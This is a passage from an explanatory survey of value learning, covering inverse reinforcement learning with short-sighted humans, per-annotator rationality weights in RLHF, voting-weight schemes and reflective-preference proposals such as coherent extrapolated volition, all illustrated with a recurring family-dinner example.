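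Mindermann and Armstrong proved that no amount of behaviour is enough to infer both a person's biases and their values without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues therefore tried two versions with different assumptions. In the first, the learner knew the person's values in 7,000 tasks and used them to learn the bias before inferring values in 1,000 others. In the second, it knew no values, but started by assuming that the person planned almost perfectly, then adjusted its model of their planning and its estimate of their values together. Both versions assumed that a person has the same bias in every task.

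The score below is the reward a perfect planner would get by acting on the inferred values, as a percentage of the highest reward possible.

| Simulated person | Learner assumes perfect planning | Learner assumes noisy rationality | Learns bias, some values known | Learns bias, starts near perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
| Short horizon | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
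| Short horizon, with noise | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 |
| Naive discounter, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |

On average, learning the bias beat both fixed assumptions. It didn't help for a short-sighted person who made no random errors. For a noisy naive discounter, it helped a great deal only when the learner was given some of the person's values. When Shah and colleagues removed the starting assumption and gave the learner none of those values, scores fell to around zero.

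All four learners in the table used the same neural network, which plans only approximately, and this approximation lowered scores by more than learning the bias raised them. When the simulated person planned perfectly, a learner with an exact planner scored 98.1%, while the two learned versions scored 86.9% and 86.2%. But the exact planner still assumed perfect planning, and it averaged only 71.9% across all twelve types because it could not account for people who erred at random. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, designers would need to combine data with what psychologists know about human biases. Better networks might have reduced the loss from approximation since 2019, but they would not supply the missing assumptions about those biases.

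For a child, "tasks with known values" might be games with a score, where the child's aim is obvious. A learner could estimate how far ahead the child plans in the game and apply that estimate to dinner. But a child who plans five moves ahead at draughts may not consider how they will feel an hour after eating. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. The parents who fed their children more healthily than themselves seemed to show more foresight for the child's plate than for their own, even at the same meal.

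### When a small modelling error stays small

If every model of human foresight is somewhat wrong, it matters how much small errors in the model distort the values a learner infers. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that the distortion can be severe in the worst case. When people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, a model can be almost exactly right about every choice probability and still lead the learner to a reward function about as wrong as possible. The proof slightly changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the learner observed. Real people have no reason to be biased in that pattern, so the result is more a limit on what can be guaranteed than a prediction of what will happen in practice.

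Hong and colleagues also prove a reassuring result for better-behaved cases:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model.

Hong and colleagues measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over the situations the person actually meets. The number c describes how sharply the person's choices respond to their values. It is positive only if choices respond in a regular way. For instance, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy this condition. Small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward, either in simulated tasks or with human data from a game of landing a spacecraft.

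The condition also holds in the dinner example, as long as the possible benefits have an upper limit, but the guarantee is weak for short-sighted people. In this example, c can be at most a quarter of the squared discount factor, which is 0.01 for a child and about 0.2 for a parent. The multiplier 2/c is therefore at least 200 for the child and about 10 for the parent. Suppose the learner thinks the child's factor is 0.25 when it is really 0.2. Given the true benefit of 4, this model predicts that the child will choose dinner 27% of the time instead of 23%, so it seems very accurate. But the learner divides the child's discounted benefit, 0.8, by 0.25 and estimates the benefit at 3.2, which is a fifth too low. If it made the same size of error for the parent, using 0.95 instead of 0.9, it would estimate 3.8.

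The theorem also assumes that a learner with the correct human model could identify a single reward function from enough data. This may not hold when the learner also has to estimate foresight.

### One shared reward and several discount factors

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) covers the problem closest to that of the family at the table. It assumes that several people ("experts") have the same reward function but different discount factors, and the learner must find the reward function and all the discount factors at once. The work was meant for practical cases such as intensive care, where some clinicians take patients off ventilators sooner than others. Earlier researchers had shown how to recover the reward from people with different discount factors, but only when the learner already knew those factors.

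Their simplest test has a start and a final destination worth 10. An expert can go straight there, or first make a stop worth 6 or one worth 7. Each attempt to move succeeds 95% of the time on the direct route, 90% on the way to the smaller stop and 60% on the way to the larger stop, and a failed attempt uses up a turn. Experts with identical values can choose different routes because their discount factors differ. An expert with a discount factor below about 0.43 goes straight for the 10. Between 0.43 and 0.88 it is better to make the smaller stop first, and above 0.88 the larger one is worth the likely delay.

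**Why the obvious method fails.** A classic form of IRL selects the reward function that maximises the total margin, across all situations, between the value of the expert's action and that of the next-best action. The obvious extension sums the margins of all the experts and lets their discount factors vary. In the test above, this produced discount factors of 0, 1 and 1, and a reward function in which the final destination was valuable and both stops were worthless.

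Under that reward function, the stops only add delay, and an expert with a discount factor of 1 does not mind delay. All three routes are equally good for the two patient experts, so whichever they took counts as optimal. The method allows these ties because the impatient expert's wide margin makes up for the others' margins of zero. In new versions of the task with different chances of success, a planner using this reward function lost on average about 21% of the achievable value.

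Yao and colleagues fix this by maximising the smallest margin instead of the total, so one expert's wide margin can no longer offset another's tie. The first of their two algorithms, MPLP-IRL, finds the choices where an expert's action can be strictly better than the alternatives, then maximises the smallest margin among them. An outer search proposes discount factors, and an inner step finds the best reward function for each.

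The second algorithm, MPMCE-IRL, is for experts who choose noisily. It finds the most random behaviour that still matches how often each expert visits each place, counting later visits for less. When researchers know the discount factors, they usually solve the easier problem of finding the reward function that makes the observed behaviour most likely. Yao and colleagues prove that when the discount factors are unknown, the most likely solution may not reproduce what the experts did. Their algorithm instead checks, for each proposed set of discount factors, whether a single reward function can reproduce every expert's behaviour closely enough.

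They ran both algorithms on the task above and on two grids, with three experts in each. One grid offered a small reward nearby and a large one far away, and the other had a route along a cliff. In every case, the algorithms ranked the experts correctly from least to most patient but did not recover their true discount factors. In the first task, MPMCE-IRL estimated factors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95 as 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98.

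The reward functions were mostly good enough to use. In new versions of the tasks, planners using MPLP-IRL's rewards lost less than 4% of the available value. Planners using MPMCE-IRL's rewards did about as well on the two grids but lost 21% in the first task, where the algorithm got the value of the starting point wrong. That loss is no better than the obvious method's in the same task, but the comparison is rough because the experts in the two tests behaved differently.

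Each additional expert with a different discount factor can add more constraints than unknowns, so fewer sets of discount factors fit. When Yao and colleagues tried discount factors in steps of 0.01 with three experts, only the true set allowed a single reward function to reproduce everyone's behaviour exactly. With only two experts in the first task, every pair of different discount factors they tried allowed this. Each pair had its own reward function, and about 40% of these functions led to losses of more than half the available value in new tasks. The dinner table is a two-expert case because all the children have one discount factor and the parent has another.

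**What a wrong discount factor does.** A learner with the wrong discount factor may not notice anything amiss, because the reward function can absorb the error. For a single expert with true discount factor γ*, and any wrong factor γ, Yao and colleagues construct a reward function that produces exactly the same behaviour:

r′(s) = r(s) + (γ* − γ) × V(s).

Here r(s) is the true reward for reaching a situation s, and V(s) is the value to the expert of everything that follows. If the learner overestimates the expert's patience, γ* − γ is negative, and the learner infers too low a reward for every situation with a good future.

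For a child who has just eaten dinner, r is 1 and V is 4. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.9 instead of 0.2 can explain the child's behaviour by setting the immediate value of dinner to 1 + (0.2 − 0.9) × 4, or −1.8. This implies that dinner tastes bad and is worth eating only for its later benefit. Adding that benefit at the assumed factor gives −1.8 + 0.9 × 4 = 1.8, the same total value the child gives dinner, so the learner's prediction of 23% exactly matches the child's behaviour. The earlier learner made a different mistake only because its immediate value for dinner was fixed at 1, so the whole error went into its estimate of the later benefit.

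The mistake matters when the options change. If a pill had the same later benefit as dinner, this learner would replace every dinner with the pill to spare the children a meal it thinks they dislike, although they enjoy dinner a little.

### Foresight that changes with the situation

A single discount factor per person may be too simple, because the same person can plan less far ahead in some situations, such as under time pressure. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) model a person as a mixture of several planners that share one reward function but look different numbers of steps ahead. A second component estimates from the situation how much each planner contributes, so the same person can look further ahead on an empty road than next to a car.

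Kim and colleagues tested the model on real people, which most work on the subject does not do. In one computer task, 52 participants crossed roads as pedestrians, and in the other, 47 participants overtook cars on a highway. The researchers fitted the model to some of the road layouts and traffic scenarios and tested it on others. It correctly predicted 64.7% of pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of drivers' actions, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for standard IRL. A version with one fixed planning depth reached 61.0% and 65.4%, so letting foresight vary seemed to improve the predictions.

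These figures measure how well the model predicts people's actions, but good prediction is not evidence that it has found what they value. Kim and colleagues also trained a model to copy the participants without inferring any reward. It predicted their actions better than the foresight model did, with accuracies of 0.689 and 0.794. In the example of the child who supposedly hates dinner, a completely wrong account of the child's values can also predict the child's choices perfectly.

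The inferred values also changed little. The reward functions from the foresight model correlated with those from standard IRL at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Repeated runs of the foresight model correlated with one another only slightly more strongly, at about 0.80 and 0.87. Modelling foresight this way improved the model of how people act much more than it changed the estimate of what they want. Kim and colleagues state that they do not treat the learned reward as the true one.

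There is weak evidence that the inferred foresight reflects something real about the participants. Pedestrians whose planning depth varied less tended to report more anxiety, with a correlation of −0.295. When Kim and colleagues took task scores into account, this fell to −0.225 and was no longer statistically significant. The link with impulsiveness was clearer for drivers than for pedestrians. The drivers' planning depths also ranged only from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds, and someone who looks five seconds ahead on a highway might still plan badly over hours or decades.

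### Whether people share a reward function

The method of comparing a child with a parent assumes that they have the same values. If dinner's later benefit is the same for both, the difference in their choices must come from foresight. The study of pedestrians and drivers does not test this assumption, because it gave each participant a separate reward function, shared only among that participant's planners. Yao and colleagues adopt the assumption as a first step and leave to future work the cases where both values and discount factors vary.

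Now suppose an adult joins the table who looks as far ahead as the parent but really does find dinner unpleasant, with an immediate value of −1.8. This adult chooses dinner 23% of the time, just like the children. A learner that assumes shared values will infer that the adult has a discount factor of 0.2 and serve dinner for the adult's own good. But the adult is right to prefer sweets, because even with the later benefit counted in full, dinner is worth 2.2 to them and sweets are worth 3.

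So the assumption leads the learner to treat a difference in taste as a lack of foresight. Defenders of equal counting worry about this kind of overruling, and it is harder to notice here because it results from a modelling assumption but looks like an estimate. The assumption also tends to favour whoever chooses the delayed benefit most often, because the learner treats that person as the most patient and attributes everyone else's lower interest in the benefit to impatience.

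A designer could relax the assumption by letting each person's values vary around a common average. The learner would then need an estimate of how much they vary. If it assumes that tastes are nearly identical, it will attribute the children's choices to limited foresight, but if it assumes that tastes differ widely, it will conclude that children dislike dinner. If tastes and foresight can both vary without limit, behaviour alone cannot show which explains the choices, so the designer needs other evidence, such as what people say about the taste or how they feel afterwards.

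Assuming shared values is a reasonable starting point for clinicians who treat the same patients and want them to recover. The assumption is plausible for a meal's effect on a child's health, but much less so for its taste. It would be false for the climate, because a family on a low-lying coast and a commuter far inland stand to lose different things from warming, and they would still disagree if both looked a century ahead.

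## The view that some people's choices should count for more

Some people know more than others about the consequences of a choice, and a learner that gives everyone's choices equal weight ignores this difference. For example, parents decide what young children eat, patients take a doctor's advice about drugs they have never tried, and pension trustees invest for workers who rarely think about retirement.

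Weighting is also easier for a designer than modelling foresight, because the designer only has to work out that the parent is the better guide, not how the child discounts the future. In the family dinner example, a weight of about 7.3 for the parent would be enough for the learner to favour dinner, although it would still underestimate dinner's later benefit.

People's choices can deserve more weight for different reasons. A doctor knows what a drug does. A parent is responsible for a child and may have the final say over dinner even if an older child knows more about nutrition. Someone may also have more at stake in a decision. A designer who gives some people's choices more weight needs to say why, because the most knowledgeable person may not be the one who is responsible or the one with the most to lose.

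### Competent judges and younger voters

The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known argument from knowledge. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he wrote that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by all or almost all people who have experienced both. By this test, the parent is a competent judge of sweets and dinner because the parent has eaten both and lived with the results, while the child has had little chance to notice what a diet does over years.

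Mill thought that even competent judges sometimes choose badly. He observed that people often take the nearer good while knowing it is the lesser one, for example when they harm their health by indulging themselves. A learner that followed him would need the judges' opinions of the two meals, because they may eat the one they think is worse.

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, published the same year, Mill applied a similar idea to elections. He wanted nearly every adult to have a vote, but he wanted educated people to have several. He rejected wealth as a qualification and proposed using occupation as a rough sign of ability, with an examination for anyone whose job did not show it. But he insisted that the people with extra votes must never be able to outvote everyone else, because they might then pass laws in their own interest. For example, an employer who understands wages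 better than a labourer does may still be a poor judge of what the labourer should earn.

In 2019, William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, proposed weighting votes by people's stake in the future. Under age-weighted voting, the youngest adults would have the most influence because they will live longest with the results. In his example, the vote of someone aged 18 to 27 counts six times as much as that of someone aged 68 or over, and the weights fall in steps between them. The scheme is fairer over a lifetime than in a single election, because everyone who lives a full life passes through every age and gets the same total weight, except for those who are already old when it starts.

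The best objection is that having a longer future does not make someone look further ahead. A 20-year-old may have sixty years to live but give most of them little thought, and has had less time to see how policies turn out. At the family table, the same rule would give the most weight to the children, who want sweets. MacAskill's defenders can reply that a young voter need not be especially patient to care more about the 2060s than someone who expects to be dead by then. But older voters may care about their grandchildren, so the proposal depends on how people of different ages actually judge, and we can't infer that from life expectancy alone.

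### Weights based on how often people are right

If a question has a right answer, mathematics can determine how much each person's vote should count. In 1982, the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed that, under certain assumptions, a group is most likely to choose correctly if it weights each vote by the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the voter's chance of being right.

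| Chance of being right | Weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

The formula follows from how evidence combines. When someone who is right 90% of the time votes for an option, the odds that it is the better one become nine times higher. If the voter is right only 60% of the time, the odds become one and a half times higher. Each independent vote multiplies the odds, and taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition.

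If each vote is weighted by the log-odds that the voter is right, one person who is right 90% of the time has a weight of about 2.20. That person should prevail against five people who are right 60% of the time, whose weights add up to about 2.03, but not against six. In a group of one expert and four of the weaker judges, a vote with equal weights gives the right answer about 79% of the time. With log-odds weights, the expert always decides, and the group is right 90% of the time.

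This result depends on strong assumptions. There must be two options, one of which is right for the whole group. Before anyone votes, both must be equally likely to be right, and wrongly choosing either one must be equally bad. The group must also know how accurate each member is, and the members' errors must be independent. If four people repeat what a fifth has said, and the fifth is right 60% of the time, their five votes together should get a weight of 0.41 instead of the 2.03 that five independent votes would get.

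The formula also assumes that each person is equally likely to be right whichever option is better. If dinner is better, a child who chooses it 23% of the time is right 23% of the time, and the formula gives this child a weight of −1.2. The child's vote for sweets would then count as evidence for dinner, which would make sense for someone who reliably gets things backwards. But if the child would choose sweets just as often when sweets were better, the choice is no evidence either way, and the correct weight is zero.

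Weighting people's judgments by the log-odds that they are right suits weather forecasters and radiologists, because their past answers can be checked. Nobody has a comparable record on how much comfort today is worth giving up for health at seventy.

### A rationality coefficient for each annotator

In RLHF, a designer can weight annotators by giving each one their own rationality coefficient. If annotator k has coefficient βₖ, the chance that they prefer option A to option B is

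e^(βₖ × r(A)) / (e^(βₖ × r(A)) + e^(βₖ × r(B))),

where r is a reward function that all the annotators share.

When the learner fits the rewards, each choice of A by annotator k pushes up the estimated gap between A and B by an amount proportional to

βₖ × (1 − the probability the model gave to that choice).

If the learner's initial estimate favors neither option, that probability is one half. A choice by someone with a coefficient of 1 then pushes the estimate with a strength of 0.5, and a choice by someone with a coefficient of 0.1 with a strength of 0.05. The learner treats the second person's choices as mostly noise, so each one changes its estimate very little.

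Suppose the designer gives the parent a coefficient of 1 and each child 0.1, and everyone makes the same number of choices. The parent chooses dinner 83% of the time, which pushes the estimate towards dinner with an average strength of 0.33. The nine children together push it towards sweets with a strength of 0.24. The fit puts dinner about 0.33 ahead. If everyone had a coefficient of 1, it would put sweets 0.89 ahead. The result switches from dinner to sweets when the children's coefficient passes about 0.14, or 1/7.3.

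The learner now serves dinner, but its model of the children is wrong. With a coefficient as low as 0.1, it models their steady preference for sweets as nearly random choice. It therefore expects them to choose dinner about 51% of the time, when they choose it 23% of the time.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023, revised 2026) points out that three well-known projects assumed a single teacher even though their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. It also shows how to estimate a person's coefficient from how often they pick the better of two options, which works only if the designer already knows which option is better. The parent therefore looks reliable only if the designer says that dinner is better than sweets, and otherwise the children do.

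Freedman and colleagues tested the estimate on two simulated teachers with true coefficients of 0.01 and 1, and the average squared error was 0.061. They call this accurate, but it corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, a quarter of the better teacher's coefficient.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues argue in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that a designer who is unsure of a coefficient should guess low. Suppose a person picks an option worth 2 less than the best one. Under the true rewards, the model gives that choice a probability of at most 14% if the assumed coefficient is 1, and at most 0.005% if it is 5. A learner that assumes the higher coefficient will therefore almost rule out the true rewards after a single mistake. Underestimating the coefficient does much less harm. If the person never makes mistakes, the true rewards remain among those that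 fit best, whatever coefficient the learner assumes.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated short-sighted people with low discount factors. Fitting a coefficient to these people generally led to better decisions than assuming a value of 1, but the decisions were often much worse than those based on a correct model of their short-sightedness. When the discount factor was 0.1, many reward functions explained the behaviour almost equally well, so the learner could not identify the true one.

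### Specialised expertise and choosing whom to ask

A single coefficient per person is often too crude, because the same parent may be a good judge of vegetables and a poor judge of video games. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let the coefficient depend on the question as well as the person. They created four simulated teachers, each with a different area of expertise, and used the teachers' feedback to train an AI on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated figure walk.

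| Who answered each question | Pole balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher chosen at random | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| The teacher with the most expertise on that question | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |

The figures are average final rewards over five runs, with standard deviations. The gain in walking is clear, but the gain in pole balancing is less certain because the runs varied almost as much as the averages differed.

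The system in this experiment had exact information about each teacher's expertise on each question, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman accept would not be feasible with real people. Their result shows how much a system might gain from this information, but not how to get it. Some questions also fell outside every teacher's expertise, and choosing the best available teacher does not help much when all of them are guessing.

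More recent methods reviewed by Liu and colleagues let reliability vary with the type of question, or estimate it from an annotator's background. Using someone's background is convenient when they have answered few questions, but it means judging them partly by how reliable similar people are.

A system that can tell its teachers apart can also decide whom to ask. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), Barnett, Freedman and colleagues chose the teacher whose next answer should most improve the learner's estimate. This may not be the most reliable teacher, since noisy choices can be more informative than perfect ones, as Chan and colleagues found.

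Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends conferences to a student. Application papers have a relevance of 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference publishes mostly application papers and another mostly benchmark papers. The first conference is better if application papers are worth 8, but the second is better if they are worth only 6. A professor with a coefficient of 50 will choose application papers over benchmark papers practically every time in both cases, so this professor's answers can't show which conference is better. A noisier professor will choose application papers more often if they are worth 8 than if they are worth 6, so those choices can help distinguish the two cases.

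This is useful only if the noise is moderate. The noisy professor in the example has a coefficient of 0.01, so he or she prefers the application paper 50.75% of the time if the gap is 3 and 50.25% if it is 1. It would take about 40,000 comparisons for these rates to differ by two standard errors. With a coefficient of 0.5, the rates would be 82% and 62%, and about twenty comparisons would be enough.

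Freedman and colleagues' system plans several steps ahead. At each step, it either recommends a conference or asks a professor for feedback. In simulations, it earned more reward than systems that collected feedback for a fixed period and then stopped learning. It usually failed to identify the best conference when it had to ask a professor at random instead of choosing which one to ask.

They also applied it to a simulated vaccine trial, in which the "teachers" were symptom surveys, antigen tests and PCR tests that differed in accuracy and cost. It identified the most effective vaccine while using few expensive tests. Never testing anyone earned slightly more reward because it avoided the cost of the tests, but it never identified the best vaccine.

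All the teachers in this work share the same values and differ only in how reliably they act on them. Freedman and colleagues set aside cases where people want different things and refer to other research on them, including a 2026 proposal by Freedman for representing different stakeholders' values when filtering an AI's output. They also warn that the estimated coefficients could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background. A system with biased estimates would ask some groups less often, and would then have fewer answers from them to correct the estimates. They suggest auditing the estimates for demographic bias and putting fairness constraints on how the system distributes its questions.

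### Raters who use the scale differently

When people score two options instead of choosing between them, those who use more of the scale get extra weight by accident. Suppose nine parents each score dinner 60 out of 100 and sweets 50, and one child scores sweets 100 and dinner 0. Sweets win by an average of 55 to 54, because the child's scores are 100 points apart and each parent's are only 10 apart.

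Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, proposes a correction for differences in how people use a scale. The method starts with a reward model trained on everyone's preferences, then fits a line for each rater:

score = slope × reward + offset.

The offset is the score a rater gives to an answer with a reward of zero, and the slope is how much their score changes for each extra unit of reward. A line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, so the method moves each rater's slope and offset towards the average for all raters. It gives the rater's own estimate a weight of τ² / (τ² + V) and the average the remaining weight, where τ² is the variance between raters and V is the uncertainty about this rater. If the two are equal, a rater with an estimated slope of 10 in a population that averages 6 gets a slope of 8.

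Raj tested this on 1,394 people who had rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100. A single line for everyone predicted their scores with a typical error of 25.5 points. Fitting a separate line for each person reduced the error to 23.7, and adding the pull towards the average reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.6% lower than with the single line. Part of the gain remained when Raj scrambled the rewards, because knowing whether someone usually gives high or low scores helps predict their next score even without information about the answer.

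The method makes scores easier to interpret but does not change how the reward model ranks answers. As long as a person's slope is positive, a higher reward still means a higher predicted score. The model predicted 68.3% of comparisons correctly both with and without the personal correction.

At the family table, a designer could go further and rescale everyone's scores to the same range before averaging them, which would let dinner win. But the designer can't tell from the scores alone whether the child merely likes extreme numbers or really does care ten times as much as each parent. Rescaling would be right in the first case, but in the second it would remove a difference that ought to count.

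### Weights that change with people's predictions

A system that serves several people over time could also adjust their weights as it learns more. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if people share the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that nobody can improve on for one person without making another worse off, maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that fixed weights are not enough when people's beliefs differ. For two people, a Pareto-optimal policy chooses whatever maximises

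w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂.

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, P₁ is the probability the first person's original beliefs gave to what the system has since observed, and E₁ is how well the first person would expect an action to turn out for them. P₂ and E₂ are the same for the second person. The person whose beliefs gave a higher probability to those observations gains weight.

In one example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If both start with a weight of 0.5 and the cake is red, Alice's effective weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

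| Division | Alice's value | Bob's value | Weighted total if the cake is red |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 30 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| All to Bob | 0 | 30 | 1.5 |

Alice gets the whole cake if it is red, and Bob gets it if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this arrangement, compared with 20 from sharing. In effect, they have made a bet that both expect to win. No fixed weights can give both of them 27, because the robot always halves the cake if the weights are nearly equal and always gives the whole cake to the same person if they are very unequal.

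The rule gives more influence to people who predict accurately, regardless of how much they care about the future. Suppose a household robot serves a grandmother who cares about the next fifty years and a grandson who cares about this week. They start with equal weights. Each day, she thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and he thinks there is an 80% chance. It rains on eight of the first ten days. The probability of this sequence under his forecasts is (0.8/0.6)⁸ × (0.2/0.4)², or about 2.5, times its probability under hers, so his share of the weight rises to 71%. If the pattern continues for thirty days, his share reaches 94%. Because he was better at forecasting rain, the robot now puts his wishes first when it decides about the family's savings.

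Patience is part of a person's utility function, which the formula takes as given. If the grandmother and grandson had agreed about the weather, their weights would have stayed equal no matter how differently they valued the future. The rule also responds sooner to short-range forecasts, so someone who is right about sea levels in 2100 gains no weight for it until events start to support the forecast.

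The argument for shifting weights depends on consent. Critch and Russell assume that both people know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and that they want a policy each expects to benefit from. They hope such agreements might persuade rival nations to share a powerful AI instead of racing to build their own. But the benefits depend on whoever loses the bet keeping to the agreement, and a small child cannot make such an agreement. The theorem also doesn't set the starting weights, so people still have to bargain over them.

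### Who sets the weights

Each of these methods gives power to whoever sets the numbers. In the family table example, a designer can get dinner by setting the children's coefficient at 0.13 or sweets by setting it at 0.15, and could describe either choice as a technical estimate.

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines this danger for any AI meant to follow a society's combined values. Its designers must decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They cannot settle these questions by consulting society's combined values, because those values are undefined until the questions are answered. Several answers may be ethically defensible, such as giving each person one vote or giving more say to those who feel more strongly. Designers can therefore choose whichever defensible rule gives the result they want. Baum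 compares this to gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party.

Outsiders can also interfere by hacking the system, deceiving its designers or changing what people value through propaganda. In Baum's most extreme case, a country kills the people whose values it opposes, and an AI that follows everyone currently alive then adopts the survivors' values. Counting everyone equally does not prevent this. It does not avoid the circularity either, because somebody still has to choose that rule. But it does have a real advantage over personal weights, because it gives a designer fewer numbers to adjust.

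Baum counts any action that changes the combined values in the actor's favour as manipulation, so he does not think all manipulation is bad. For example, teaching ethics changes what people value, and the campaign for women's suffrage changed whose values counted. The designers therefore need a separate standard for telling good influence from bad. Baum suggests asking whether society's existing decision process supports the action, whether the action improves the rules for who counts and how, and whether it is right according to an ethical theory that does not depend on combining people's values. The last test matters most where the existing process is corrupt. If a dictatorship's laws permit killing opponents, for example, the first two tests might not rule out the killing.

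Institutions outside the laboratory could help enforce such a standard. Baum mentions law enforcement, civil society, journalists and diplomacy, and recommends adapting the safeguards as real systems appear, since the few systems that existed in 2024 were mostly for research.

Designers could also limit what the combined values decide. Baum describes a hybrid system that mainly tries to maximise people's experienced welfare and follows their combined values wherever doing so would not significantly reduce that welfare. Similarly, a family could require every meal to meet a basic standard of nutrition and let everyone vote among the meals that do. The weight of each person's vote would then matter less, because the family could not end up with sweets for dinner every night, whatever the weights. Someone would still have to set the standard, and Baum warns that designers can manipulate any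 ethical framework, including one based on welfare.

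## The view that machines should learn from considered judgement

A child who chooses sweets over dinner at age six may say at sixteen that dinner would have been better. Most of the methods described so far start from the choice and try to correct for what the child overlooked. It might be simpler to start from the later opinion. On this view, a machine should learn from what people endorse after thinking about it, with better information or in hindsight, rather than from their behaviour.

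A learner that knew people's reflective judgements would not have to estimate anyone's discount factor. But people have not reflected on most of their choices, so someone has to ask them, predict what they would say, or wait until they have lived with the results.

### Preferences, interests and values

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six possible targets for an AI. It could follow instructions literally, the way King Midas's wish was granted when everything he touched turned to gold. It could instead follow the intention behind the instructions, but intentions can be misinformed or harmful, and a fast system may often have to act before anyone has formed one.

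The third target is revealed preferences, which IRL tries to recover from people's behaviour. Gabriel objects that people prefer some things that harm them, because of ignorance, addiction or severe hyperbolic discounting. People also have preferences about how others should live, and they adapt to hardship. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's observation that someone who has had few opportunities may be more easily reconciled to deprivation. An AI that learned from this person's choices would infer that they need very little.

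An AI could instead follow informed preferences (also called ideal preferences), meaning what a person would want if they were rational and had the relevant facts. To find these, the designer has to correct the preferences people actually show, the step that Infante and colleagues criticised as purification. Gabriel, drawing on the philosopher David Hume, adds that good reasoning and full information are compatible with any goal, including a harmful one. A smoker can know everything about lung cancer and still want to smoke. Some philosophers answer that a rational person would also reject worthless goals, such as spending a lifetime counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which goals reason rules out.

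Interests are what is objectively good for a person, such as health, education, autonomy and friendship. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about these than about what rationality requires. An AI that acted in the child's interests would serve dinner regardless of what the child thought, now or later. But stealing can be in someone's interest too, and a list of interests does not determine how to weigh one person's interests against another's.

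The last target is values, by which Gabriel means beliefs about what an AI morally ought to do. He favours principles that combine the other targets, such as letting people direct an AI as they like unless this harms someone else. Since people hold different moral beliefs, he thinks finding a fair way to choose principles matters more than finding the true moral theory. He wants principles that people with different beliefs can endorse on reflection, so considered judgement has a role even where an AI does not follow anyone's preferences.

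### Extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applied the idea of informed preferences to humanity as a whole. An AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act on the wishes that converge.

In the simplest case, described on LessWrong, Fred wants a diamond and asks for the wrong box. A friend who knows that the diamond is in box B can infer that Fred really wants box B. Fred is missing only one fact, and he would agree as soon as he saw inside. The case is similar for a child who would choose dinner after learning how hungry they will be at bedtime.

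Predicting what someone would want if they were wiser is much harder. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist curious about a mathematical puzzle. If the hunter-gatherer learned everything the computer scientist knows, he might lose interest in becoming chief, but it is unclear whether this would reveal what he wanted all along. The result could also depend on what he learned first and from whom. One person may expect to become wiser by studying logic and another by going to church, and the AI would have to decide which of these improved selves to consult.

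Requiring convergence limits the damage, because the AI acts only where the predicted wishes agree, but this may leave it little to act on. The main difficulty with the proposal is that the agreement might not have appeared if the AI had imagined people's development differently. Nobody can check the prediction against the judgement of the improved person, because that person doesn't exist.

### Preferences about preferences

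Stuart Armstrong suggests in *Learning (meta-)preferences* that a machine could use the opinions people already have about their own desires, without imagining wiser versions of those people. His model starts with the preferences that behaviour reveals and corrects them for bias. Something counts as a bias only if the person regards it as one. For example, a person may wish they were not prejudiced, or may try to make consistent choices over time and fail.

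This gives a direct way to distinguish short-sightedness from a preference for the present. Impatient people are short-sighted by their own standard if they regret their impatience, but not if they are content with it. The test works less well for a six-year-old, who may have no opinion about their own impatience.

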